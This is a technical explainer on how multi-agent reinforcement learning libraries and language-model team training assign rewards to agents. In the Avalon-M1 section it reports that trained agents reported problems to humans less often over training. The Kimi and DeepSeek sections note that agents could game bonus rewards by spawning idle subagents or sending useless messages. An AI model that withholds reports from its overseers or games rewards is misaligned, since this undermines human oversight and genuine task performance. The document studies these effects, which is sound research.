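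Because EPyMARL sums the rewards, 49.42 is the average number of deliveries by all four robots together, and each robot received credit for deliveries it had nothing to do with. Individual rewards would remove this noise and might have helped at least IQL. Papoudakis and colleagues mention a non-cooperative setting as a possible way to make the warehouse easier to learn. But robots can get stuck in its narrow passages, and a robot rewarded only for its own deliveries has less reason to let another pass. The benchmark had no runs with individual rewards, so it can't show which effect is larger.

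Two tasks have opposing sides, so they had to be changed before summing rewards made sense. For Predator-Prey, the benchmark's name for `simple_tag`, Papoudakis and colleagues first trained all the agents with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, then had the trained prey play against new predators without learning further. Only the predators' rewards count. They did the same with the adversary in another particle game. In EPyMARL, a user has to request the pretrained opponent. Otherwise, the default sum would include the prey's reward, which causes the problem described in the section on PettingZoo.

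### What "independent" means in IPPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update, which makes it safer to reuse the same batch of experience a few times. Its two best-known multi-agent versions are IPPO (independent PPO) and MAPPO (multi-agent PPO). The two algorithms do not differ in their rewards, even though the names make IPPO agents sound selfish and MAPPO agents sound like a team.

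A study by Yu and colleagues that first appeared in 2021 did much to establish IPPO and MAPPO as standard baselines. Both methods train a critic, a second network that predicts expected returns. IPPO's critic receives only one agent's own observation, while MAPPO's also receives information about the whole game, which is needed only in training. Yu and colleagues state that both versions "operate in settings where agents share a common reward".

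The confusion is understandable because the same paper's review of earlier work says that in decentralised learning each agent independently optimises its own reward. By that description, IPPO as the study uses it would not count as decentralised learning. In the foraging example, IPPO under EPyMARL's defaults trains both agents on a reward of 0.3, as MAPPO does.

Yu and colleagues' football experiments illustrate the distinction. Each player already observes the full state of the game, so a critic with global information adds nothing, and the researchers treat IPPO and MAPPO as the same algorithm there. In a scenario with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88% of games and QMIX in 8%. All the players trained on summed rewards, so the result is evidence about the learning algorithms and does not show whether summing was a good idea.

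The StarCraft results have the same limitation. The table shows median win rates over six training runs.

| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO with separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 80.4 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 13.0 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 | not reported |

The critic's inputs made little difference on most of these maps, but they mattered more on 27m_vs_30m, which has 27 agents. Sharing weights mattered a great deal on the hard maps. On MMM2, agents with a shared network won 91% of battles, while those with separate networks won 13%. But all of these agents trained on a team reward, so neither comparison tests selfish training. If a paper reports an advantage for "independent" agents, it is worth checking whether the word refers to their weights, their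 critics or their rewards.

Yu and colleagues also had to decide how to handle an agent's reward after it dies. In SMAC, agents were dead for about 20% of their time steps on most maps. The researchers tried leaving these steps out of training, but they point out that the code must then add all the team's later rewards to the step at which the unit died. Otherwise, a marine that sacrificed itself would get no credit for the victory that followed, and the objective would become partly selfish. It worked best to keep the steps and give the critic an input that was blank except for the dead agent's index.

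### TorchRL copies a team reward but doesn't create one

TorchRL takes a different approach from EPyMARL's. To estimate advantages, its versions of MAPPO and IPPO use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which compares each reward with the critic's predictions before and after it. For agent $i$ at step $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big(r_{i,t+k} + \gamma V_{i,t+k+1} - V_{i,t+k}\big).$$

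$V_{i,t}$ is the critic's prediction of the return from step $t$ onwards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of later steps fades.

The formula needs one reward per agent, but a cooperative environment may supply only one for the team. According to PyTorch's *MultiAgentGAE*, TorchRL copies the team reward to every agent if the reward data have no dimension for agents, an operation called broadcasting. Otherwise, it leaves the rewards unchanged.

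In the foraging step, TorchRL passes on rewards of 0.3 and 0, whereas EPyMARL gives both agents 0.3 by default. A TorchRL user who wants prosocial training has to sum the rewards before they reach the advantage estimator. The check covers only the shape of the data, so two equal individual rewards also pass through unchanged, which has the same effect as broadcasting.

Agents can have different advantages even when they receive the same reward. Suppose the foraging step ends the episode, and the critic predicted a return of 0.2 for agent 1 and 0.35 for agent 2. If both receive the team reward of 0.3, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.05, so training makes agent 1's action more likely and agent 2's less likely. With individual rewards of 0.3 and 0, the advantages would be +0.1 and −0.35.

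PyTorch's *MAPPOLoss* describes separate rewards as a layout for "competitive settings". This is too narrow, because agents in foraging can have separate rewards and still need each other's help. According to PyTorch's *IPPOLoss*, TorchRL's version of IPPO has the same structure as MAPPO and differs only in the critic that the user supplies.

TorchRL's default of standardising advantages separately for each agent does affect selfish training. If agent 1's advantages are +3 and −3 and agent 2's are +0.3 and −0.3, both agents end up with +1 and −1. Standardising them together would give about ±1.41 for agent 1 and ±0.14 for agent 2. When the two agents share a policy, the default therefore stops the one with the larger rewards from dominating the update. But because it rescales each agent's part, the policy no longer trains on the plain sum of the gradients of each agent's own return.

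TorchRL's QMIX, which PyTorch's *Multi-Agent Objectives* describes, needs a single reward for the same reason as EPyMARL's.

### Defaults in other libraries

*BenchMARL* (2023) introduced a library, built on TorchRL, for running the same comparison across many algorithms and environments. Each experiment combines an algorithm, a task and a model. The reward format depends on the task. Melting Pot's tasks provide individual rewards, SMACv2's provide one team reward, and the particle games include both kinds. If a user selects QMIX for a Melting Pot game, some part of the code has to merge the players' rewards, and the user can't tell how from the task's name.

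JaxMARL and Mava are libraries written for JAX, which can run many copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor. In both libraries, a reader can find whose reward an agent learns from in the code around each environment and the line of the training script that reads the reward.

| Library | Individual rewards by default | How to change or check it |
|---|---|---|
| EPyMARL | Summed, with the total given to every agent | `common_reward=False`, or `reward_scalarisation="mean"` |
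| TorchRL (MAPPO and IPPO) | Kept separate | Sum them before estimating advantages |
| BenchMARL | Depends on the task and algorithm | Check the task's reward format and the algorithm's code |
| JaxMARL and Mava | Depends on the environment and script | Check the environment wrapper and the training script |

BenchMARL pairs each version with a default configuration and asks users not to change task settings, so that others can reproduce their results. If researchers followed that advice, a reader can work out which rewards the agents trained on from the BenchMARL version, the task and the algorithm. With EPyMARL, a reader also needs the value of `common_reward`, because the same version can train the same algorithm with that setting on or off.

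## RLlib and vectorised wrappers: whose experience trains which policy

RLlib, the training library behind most of the Melting Pot contest entries, keeps each agent's reward separate, as TorchRL does. Its multi-agent settings mainly control which policy acts for each agent and learns from that agent's experience. When several agents use one policy, RLlib pools their experience into one batch but does not add up their rewards. Pooling experience is easy to confuse with adding up rewards, partly because RLlib's main progress score does add them up.

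### From the reward dictionary to one update

RLlib is part of Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines. According to Ray's *Multi-agent environments*, an environment's `step` function returns a dictionary of rewards with an entry for each agent, much like PettingZoo's. An agent can receive a reward even on a step when it didn't act. If agent A's move helps agent B, the environment can enter the reward under B's name, so it counts towards B's return and not A's.

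The user assigns agents to policies through `policy_mapping_fn`, which takes an agent's name and returns the name of a policy. In Ray's traffic example, all the traffic lights use one policy, and each car gets one of two car policies at random. RLlib stores these assignments with each episode, so the same car can train one policy in one episode and the other in the next. The `policies_to_train` setting lets the user freeze some policies.

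The user can also leave the mapping out. In Ray's source code, the default function ignores the agent's name and always returns `"default_policy"`, so all the agents share one set of weights. In *Multi agent use same policy*, zzchuman wanted to run nine agents on one network, and a reply explained that the shared policy still receives only one agent's observations at a time. RLlib therefore trains a shared policy on individual rewards by default.

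Suppose agents A and B both use the default policy and play an episode of ten steps. RLlib keeps a separate record of each agent's observations, actions and rewards. According to Ray's *Learner connector pipelines*, the library then extracts the data from these records, groups it by policy and converts it to arrays. The two records become one batch of 20 rows, each pairing an agent's action with that agent's own reward.

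PPO, the policy-gradient method in these examples, then requires an advantage for every row. In the forum thread *Two quick questions about GAE's implementation in RLlib*, a user who read the code reports that RLlib runs the whole batch through the critic at once, then goes through each agent's record separately, comparing that agent's rewards with the critic's predictions. An error trace in another thread, *KeyError*, shows that, for each policy, RLlib multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The average over all 20 rows gives one loss and one update to the weights, which is the own-return update from the first section.

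Some projects sum the agents' losses, which is easy to mistake for summing their rewards. *Minimal example for multi-agent RL in RLLib with differentiable communication channel* discounts each agent's rewards separately, then sums the agents' PPO losses to train one network. Each agent is still trained selfishly, because its advantages multiply only its own action probabilities.

RLlib's PPO has long standardised advantages once per policy, over the whole pooled batch. Ray's description of the current pipeline doesn't mention this step, so it's worth checking the code when using a recent version. How advantages are standardised can determine what a shared policy learns, as the next example shows.

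### When one of two agents should refuse

The forum post *Multi agent policy optimization in competitive settings* describes two agents that share a network. Acting alone, A earns 35 and B earns 55. If they cooperate, each earns 50. The poster expects B to refuse, since it earns more alone, but worries that RLlib might maximise the sum of the rewards. In that case the agents would cooperate, because cooperating raises their total from 90 to 100.

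RLlib trains on each agent's own reward, but the agents may cooperate anyway. Suppose cooperation happens only if both agents choose it, which they do with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. Their expected rewards are

$$V_A = 35 + 15\,p_A p_B, \qquad V_B = 55 - 5\,p_A p_B.$$

If the other agent cooperates with probability $q$, the own-reward gradient towards cooperating is $+15q$ for A and $-5q$ for B.

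If a policy's input doesn't identify which agent it is controlling, it has the same probability of cooperating for both. The pooled batch adds the two agents' gradients, giving $+10q$, so training raises that probability until both always cooperate. B receives 50 instead of 55 because the weight change that lowers B's reward by 5 also raises A's by 15.

If the observations include each agent's identity, the network can learn a separate probability for each agent. B's probability then falls to zero. A's rises at first, but once B always refuses, A's choice makes no difference.

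| Rewards used in training | Policy can't tell A from B | Policy can tell A from B |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | Both cooperate, total 100 | B refuses, total 90 |
| The sum | Both cooperate, total 100 | Both cooperate, total 100 |

So a user who sees both agents cooperating can't conclude that RLlib summed their rewards. Without identities, the two kinds of training always give the same result in this game, because both agents' rewards depend only on whether both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the results differ even though the two players are interchangeable.

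Standardising each agent's advantages separately would change the result for the policy without identities. A's reward switches between two values 15 apart and B's between two values 5 apart, and both switch at the same time. Dividing each agent's advantages by their own spread makes A's gain and B's loss equally large, so the two gradients cancel on average and the policy learns nothing from the game. Standardising over the pooled batch divides both agents' advantages by the same number, so A's gain stays three times as large as B's loss and the policy learns to cooperate.

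### Giving RLlib agents a team reward

The simplest way to get a team reward is to change or wrap the environment so that the reward dictionary lists the agents' total reward under every agent's name. Users can also add only part of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. A reply to GCid in *Share rewards in a cooperative multiagent environment* recommends this for two agents that should help each other. If each agent in the example above receives its own reward plus a fraction $w$ of the other's, B's gradient towards cooperating becomes $(15w - 5)q$, so B learns to cooperate if $w$ is more than one third.

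Users can change the rewards just before training without changing the environment. RLlib lets them add custom code, called a connector, at the start of the process that builds the training batch. According to Ray's documentation, a connector can access all the agents' data and rewards. The documentation's example adds a bonus of $1/N$ to the reward when an agent has seen an observation $N$ times. The connector writes the new rewards back into the episode records, and RLlib's default code then copies them into the batch.

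A connector could replace each agent's reward with the team's total in the same way, but it should compute the totals before it changes any record. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 2. If the connector overwrites A's reward with the total of 3 and then adds up the rewards again for B, B gets 5 instead of 3. In a turn-based game, the connector also has to match rewards by environment time step, because the tenth entries in two agents' records may come from different steps.

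In RLlib's older interface, users could change rewards in a function called `on_postprocess_trajectory`, which a reply in the thread *How to recompute the advantage in learning (ppo)* recommends for adjusting the batch. RLlib called this function after computing the advantages, so users who changed the rewards there also had to recompute the advantages, or the policy would keep learning from the old rewards.

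The third option is to group the agents with `with_agent_groups()`, which is still in Ray's current documentation. This method sums the rewards in each group and keeps the individual ones in a separate field, `individual_rewards`. According to the documentation, algorithms such as QMIX need this method.

Besides summing the rewards, grouping makes RLlib treat the members as a single agent that receives all their observations and chooses all their actions. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then trains one central policy for the whole group, whereas a shared policy without grouping chooses each agent's action from that agent's own observation. If grouped agents cooperate better than ungrouped ones, the cause could be the summed reward, the extra information or the joint choice of actions. Grouping also requires all members to act at the same time, which rules out turn-based games.

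The documentation's example calls `env.with_agent_groups(env, {...})`, which passes the environment where the method expects the list of groups, so the method is worth testing before use. A line above the example excludes it from automatic testing, which may be why the mistake remains.

### A headline score that training doesn't target

GCid trained two agents with a shared policy to cover an area together. Each agent lost a little reward at every step and gained a little for a correct action, and both received 1 when the team reached its goal. After at least a million steps, the agents were reaching their goals but not cooperating. GCid noticed that RLlib's main score, `episode_reward_mean`, combined both agents' rewards, and wondered whether the rewards were set up wrongly.

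The reply explained that Tune, Ray's tool for managing experiments, reports the sum of the agents' rewards and uses it to pick the best checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). The policy itself trains on the rewards the environment gives each agent. The "mean" in the score's name is an average over episodes, not over agents. The thread concerns an older version of RLlib, and newer versions may define the score differently.

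GCid's agents shared the bonus for reaching the goal but no other rewards. They also received a penalty when the areas they covered overlapped. As with collisions in `simple_spread`, selfish training gives an agent no credit for sparing its partner that penalty. This may be part of why the agents were slow to cooperate, but nobody in the thread tested it.

Choosing checkpoints by total reward can also give a user a policy that training was moving away from. Suppose the policy can tell apart the two agents from the earlier example, which earn 35 and 55 alone. Each agent's probability of cooperating starts at 0.5 and follows the gradient of that agent's own reward.

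| Point in training | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 38.75 | 53.75 | 92.5 |
| Highest total | 71% | 41% | 39.3 | 53.6 | 92.9 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 35 | 55 | 90 |

The total rises slightly, then falls below where it started. A user who keeps the checkpoint with the highest total gets a policy under which B still cooperates 41% of the time. The forum user wanted B to refuse, and the policy that does so has the lowest total of the three.

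In a zero-sum game such as Ray's rock-paper-scissors example, the players' rewards sum to zero whatever their policies, so the total can't identify the best checkpoint. In the tic-tac-toe example, wins and losses also cancel out, but the code subtracts 0.5 whenever a player chooses an occupied square, so the total measures only how many illegal moves the players make. The documentation gives this penalty as 5 in the text and 1 in the comments.

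According to Ray, RLlib reports training statistics for each policy separately. When agents A and B share a policy, these statistics don't show how B is doing, so a user who wants to know that should log each agent's return. Changing the environment to give every agent the total reward also inflates the combined score. If A and B cooperate and earn 100 between them, each now receives 100, so their combined score is 200 even though they behave as before.

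### Agents as parallel copies of a single-agent task

PettingZoo's tutorials also show how to train several agents with Stable-Baselines3, a library designed for single-agent learning. They do this with SuperSuit, a collection of wrappers for PettingZoo environments. Single-agent libraries often run several copies of a game at once to collect experience faster, an arrangement called a vectorised environment. SuperSuit's `pettingzoo_env_to_vec_env_v1` makes one multi-agent game look like a vectorised environment with one copy per agent.

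In `simple_spread`, if the agents' rewards for a step are −1.5, −1.5 and −1.0, Stable-Baselines3 treats them as coming from three separate games. It computes each agent's advantages from that agent's own rewards, then trains one policy on the pooled data. The user therefore gets individual rewards and shared weights without having chosen either. In Pistonball, where all the pistons receive the same reward, the same code trains the policy on a team reward.

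A user can also run several real games in parallel. Eight games of Pistonball with 20 pistons each are then treated as 160 separate games, and the training code doesn't distinguish pistons in the same game from pistons in different ones. Adding up each game's rewards is therefore much easier before the conversion than after it. Adding up all 160 rewards would credit pistons for moving balls in other games.

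The reported return can also differ from RLlib's. If the user adds Stable-Baselines3's monitoring wrapper after the conversion, the wrapper averages over the apparent games, which gives the average return per agent. For A and B acting alone, that average is 45, whereas RLlib's total is 90.

### Does sharing weights combine rewards?

Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues write in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) that sharing weights "combined the received rewards" of robots in a warehouse. Taken literally, this would mean that when one robot delivers a shelf, the others also get credit. The phrase is easy to read that way because EPyMARL, which some of the same researchers built, does sum rewards.

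The paper's method automatically decides which agents should share a policy, producing something like RLlib's policy mapping. Before the main training, the agents act at random, and a neural network learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. To do this, the network has to compress each agent's identity into a few numbers, and agents with similar abilities and goals end up with similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the agents by these numbers, and each group gets its own policy.

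Christianos and colleagues compared this method with separate networks and with one network shared by all agents, with and without the agent's index as an input. In their warehouse, each robot has a colour and earns 1 only for delivering a shelf of that colour. The table gives the highest average returns, summed over all agents.

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with index | One network per group |
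|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse, 8 robots | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft map MMM2, 10 units | 72.3 | 128.8 | 168.4 | 179.5 |

The remark about combined rewards is meant to explain why separate networks failed with eight and sixteen robots. But in the paper's formulas, each agent trains on its own reward $r_t^i$, and only the StarCraft map is listed as having a shared reward. The remark makes more sense as a description of pooled experience. Deliveries are rare, and a robot with its own network can learn only from the few it makes itself. The eight-robot task has four robots of each colour, so a network for one colour can learn from four robots' deliveries. When one of them delivers a shelf, training reinforces only that robot's actions, but the update also changes how the other three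 act because they use the same weights.

The StarCraft results support this reading. Every unit already receives the team reward, so sharing weights did not combine separate rewards. One network with an index still earned more than twice as much as separate networks. The returns are apparently summed over ten units, which is why they look large for SMAC. Divided by ten, 179.5 is about 18, just below the nominal maximum of 20. Sharing weights can evidently help a great deal without changing any unit's reward. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units on this map need to act in similar ways, and that sharing may also make it easier to learn which units contributed to the team reward.

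Their results also suggest that B may struggle to learn to refuse if it shares a network with A. In a simpler task, agents had to move to the landmark of their own colour without seeing which colour they were. A shared network that received each agent's index had all the information it needed, but its returns dropped sharply with only three colours, and enlarging the network didn't fix this. Christianos and colleagues conclude that agents with different goals interfere with one another's learning when they share weights. An RLlib user who wants B to refuse can add the agents' identities to their observations, but mapping A and B to separate policies is more reliable.

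## Reward assignment when the agents are copies of one language model

When the shared network is a language model, its copies are easy to distinguish because each receives a prompt that describes its role. One model can act as a manager, a programmer and a reviewer at the same time, with a separate context (the text read and written so far) for each role. As with marines or pistons, the training code has to determine whose reward each agent learns from, but here it must do so for every piece of text the model writes.

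### From actions to tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning each token is an action, and the context is the observation. If agent $k$ writes token $x_{k,t}$ in context $c_{k,t}$, the policy-gradient rule from the first section becomes, for a team of $N$ agents,

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{t} A_{k,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{k,t} \mid c_{k,t})\Big].$$

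Reward assignment comes down to the choice of $A_{k,t}$, the advantage attached to each token.

Popular methods for training a single agent compare each attempt's return with the average return of several attempts at the same task, then give every token in the attempt the same advantage, even tokens that contributed nothing. With several agents, developers can compute one advantage for the whole attempt or one for each agent, and they can leave some agents' tokens out of training.

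Training normally updates the model only on the text each agent wrote. When a specialist messages its manager, the update changes how likely the specialist is to write that message, while the same words in the manager's context are only input. The model therefore learns to send useful messages only if the sender gets some credit for what the recipient does with them.

### One return for the whole organisation

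*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives every token in a team the same advantage. The agents are all copies of one 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, and differ only in their contexts. A lead agent called the CEO receives the task, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, with roles such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files, post on a message board, and can read everything their teammates have read or written.

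The environments attach each reward to a tool call, which is an action such as running a command or submitting an answer. Every call belongs to one agent, so the training code could have kept a separate return for each agent. Zarov and colleagues point out that agents may have different reward streams, and then deliberately add them up. If $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at token $t$ of agent $k$'s record, that agent's own return $G_k$ and the organisation's return $R$ for one attempt are

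$$G_k = \sum_{t} r_{k,t}, \qquad R = G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_N,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents that took part. Only $R$ is used in training. Later rewards are not discounted. In most environments, the code compares this total with those of the other attempts in a group of 16.

Each reward enters the sum once, through the agent that made the call, so adding agents doesn't inflate the return the way EPyMARL did when it summed 20 copies of Pistonball's team reward. A specialist that finishes early and leaves is still trained on the rewards the team earns afterwards, like the marine that dies before its team wins.

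Suppose a lead and a specialist attempt a task twice. The task gives 1 point for each bug fixed, assigned to the call that submits the fix. In the first attempt, the specialist checks the lead's work and reports mistakes, and the lead submits 8 fixes. In the second, they work separately and submit 3 fixes each. The table shows each return minus the average of the two attempts.

| | Lead, attempt 1 | Specialist, attempt 1 | Lead, attempt 2 | Specialist, attempt 2 |
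|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Advantage from the team's return | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage from each agent's own return | +2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

Training with the collective advantage makes the specialist more likely to check. Training with individual returns has the opposite effect, because the specialist gets no reward for checking and would do better to compete for the calls that are rewarded.

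The collective rule is imprecise. If the specialist also spent an hour on a dead end in the first attempt, those tokens get +1 too. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches to average out such errors, starting with 200 groups per update and rising to as many as 900. They doubt that the method alone will scale to hundreds of agents.

### Penalties, masks and a deadline

A few parts of Avalon's training depend on what an individual agent did. The code ignores an agent's tokens when the agent repeats itself at length, and ignores turns in which a tool call ends up in the model's private reasoning. It also penalizes a turn with a malformed tool call by 0.1 per token, and a step whose tool call fails by 0.05 per token. The wording suggests that these penalties apply to the faulty text itself, which would make them a small exception to the shared advantage.

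Another penalty applies when the CEO hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, and it grows with each unfilled place. It is meant to make the model practise working in a team, so teamwork does not increase during training only because it helps with the tasks.

A team reward also gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent could eventually earn the same total alone. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each attempt at a deadline and count only what the team has earned by then. The deadline rises from 2 hours at the start of training to just over 5 hours at the end. A deadline works best in tasks that give reward along the way, such as software projects scored by the share of tests passed. Teams get no extra reward for finishing early, since only their total at the deadline counts.

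Tasks about growing wealth use a different formula that makes the model more averse to ruin. The formula changes how much a good or bad total counts, but the resulting advantage still goes to the whole team.

### What the trained teams could do

Training lasted 200 steps and used 147 environments. On 16 benchmarks kept out of training, the average score rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. The average covers four team sizes, including a single agent working alone, so it measures general improvement as well as better teamwork. About a fifth of the training attempts also used a single agent.

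The comparison between team sizes comes closer to isolating the effect of teamwork. After training, a team of up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 points on average over all 16. Zarov and colleagues added two controls for the team's extra computation. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. In the other, eight agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

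| Benchmark (score in %) | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 8 specialists | One agent, same tokens as 8 | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| FrontierFinance | 38.1 | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.7 | 41.7 |
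| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard set (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The eight-specialist team did worse than one agent on two coding benchmarks and about the same on a third, ProgramBench (31.2% against 30.6%). Two specialists seem to help on SWE-Bench Pro, but the gap is only four tasks out of 51, each attempted once.

Most of the accuracy gain comes from using more computation. Where teams beat the single agent, having a single agent write as much as the team recovers about four fifths of the gain. The team's clearer benefit is speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate how long each attempt would take at fixed token speeds, counting only the longest chain of dependent steps. By this measure, the single agent needed about three times as long as the team for similar scores, and the separate attempts needed nearly twice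 as long. A proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132.

The gains also depend on training. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which starts from the same base model but was trained differently afterwards, scored 2.7 points lower on average as a team of eight specialists than as a single agent in the same set-up. One possible reason, given in the paper, is that the model had trouble using the unfamiliar tools.

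### The comparison that Avalon-M1 lacks

These comparisons all vary the number of agents, the amount of computation or the model. None trains a second model on individual returns in the same environments, even though the rewards could be separated by agent. The results show that giving every agent the same advantage can be enough to train a useful team, much as Yu and colleagues found that a team reward alone was enough on StarCraft. The comparisons don't show that a shared advantage works better than individual returns, or that it caused the behaviour the teams developed.

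The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. A collective reward should have this effect, because it rewards each agent as much for a teammate's progress as for its own. But the average attempt also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, which gave agents more time to offer help at least once. Selfish specialists might also learn to offer help if teammates helped them in return.

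The evidence that peer review increased is firmer, because the tokens used for it rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour of team activity, a rate that accounts for longer attempts. It still isn't clear whether a model trained on individual returns would have learned to review less.

Training on a shared reward also didn't make the model more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested checkpoints on games not used in training. In a stag hunt, eight players each choose between a safe payoff and a larger, risky one that needs six of them. The share taking the risk fell from 98% to 56%. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool, contributions peaked at 81% of what players had and ended near 50%, but they stayed between 94% and 97% when players could punish one another. In the stag hunt, the safe payoff came up increasingly often in the model's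 reasoning, but the reasoning did not become more openly self-interested.

The researchers also tested whether agents would take harmful actions and whether they would report problems to humans. The agents almost always refused to take part in harm, but reporting declined over training in two of three scenarios and stayed low. In the third, it fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but say their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, individual returns would not by themselves fix the problem, because splitting up the same rewards doesn't create one for reporting. They plan to experiment with a reward for reporting, which would test their explanation.

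### Training the manager and freezing the workers

Moonshot AI avoided the choice in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by training only the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. The subagents run on fixed, earlier checkpoints. Training leaves their text out and treats their answers as observations, like the output of a search engine.

The developers give two reasons for this: unclear credit assignment and unstable training. A subagent can do its job badly even when the final answer is correct, or well even when it is wrong. In the bug-fixing example, this rule would give the lead's tokens +1 and −1 and ignore the specialist's. A bad specialist would never be rewarded for a good lead's work, but a good specialist wouldn't improve.

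The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it otherwise tended to settle into doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards the share of subtasks that get finished. The last part scores the result of the task. Training gradually lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end only the result counts.

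Like Avalon's deadline, Kimi's limit on steps favours parallel work. It counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, not 53. Splitting the 30-step job between two subagents that take 15 steps each would lower the count to 16, while adding subagents elsewhere would not lower it at all.

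On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. This result shows that training only the orchestrator can work. Avalon-M1 shows that training every agent can work too, so credit assignment evidently does not prevent joint training. Testing whether freezing the subagents hurts performance would require training the same model both ways, which neither project did. Outsiders would struggle to run that comparison with Kimi's method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes it as the most openly documented industrial system of its kind, but concludes that the public details of the optimiser, data and ablations are not enough to reproduce it.

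### A bonus for working together

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which a lead agent creates teammates that edit the same code and message one another. The reward is the team's score on the task, plus a bonus for delegating and communicating, minus a penalty for the time taken. That time is measured by the longest chain of dependent work, as in Avalon's speed comparison.

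The penalty goes further than Avalon's deadline, because finishing earlier improves the reward even when the result is the same. Agents may collect the bonus by sending messages that don't help, a risk Kimi's developers also had to deal with. Kimi phases out its extra rewards, but DeepSeek's description doesn't mention doing so. The description also doesn't specify whether the reward trains all the agents' tokens or only the lead's, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether a "team reward" means Avalon's rule or Kimi's.

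The multi-agent version beat the single agent at every time limit on two software benchmarks. On 172 selected ProgramBench tasks, 30.0% of its attempts nearly or fully solved the task within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for the single agent. These results appear to contradict Avalon's on coding, but we can't conclude from the difference which reward is better for coding, because the two projects used different models, tools, tasks and scoring. DeepSeek also compared the strongest multi-agent configurations it had observed with the strongest single-agent ones, which could exaggerate the gap if it tried more multi-agent configurations.

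### Rewards that partly overlap

Between one advantage for everybody and fully separate returns, developers can give each agent a mixture. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, do this for models that debate a question over several turns. A separate network, the verifier, estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. Write $v_{t,a}$ for its score for agent $a$'s answer in turn $t$. With $A$ agents and $T$ turns, the reward for that answer is

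$$r_{t,a} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} v_{t',j}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}\right].$$

The formula therefore rewards an agent for its own current answer and for all agents' later answers, which its arguments may have influenced. Suppose two agents debate for two turns without discounting. They score 0.2 and 0.8 in the first turn, then 0.9 and 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.8. Each agent's first-turn reward is the average of its own first-turn score and that 0.8, which gives 0.5 and 0.8. This reward is partly prosocial because it includes the other agent's later score. No answers follow the last turn, so each agent's reward there is only its own score, 0.9 or 0.7.

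Park and colleagues also analyse when agents that maximise their own returns will collaborate. In their simplest model, two agents each choose in two turns whether to contribute an exploratory idea or work alone. Working alone gives a higher immediate reward, say 0.5 rather than 0.3, but once either agent has contributed, both can earn a higher reward. With these numbers, the analysis predicts that the agents will collaborate if that later reward exceeds 0.7, so individual returns can produce cooperation when each agent benefits enough.

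In longer versions of this game, an agent trained against a partner with fixed habits tended to avoid collaborating, while two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. This is weak evidence against Kimi's use of frozen subagents, because the toy game is a poor model of Kimi's setup. Kimi's orchestrator is rewarded for the whole task, and its subagents carry out the work they are given.

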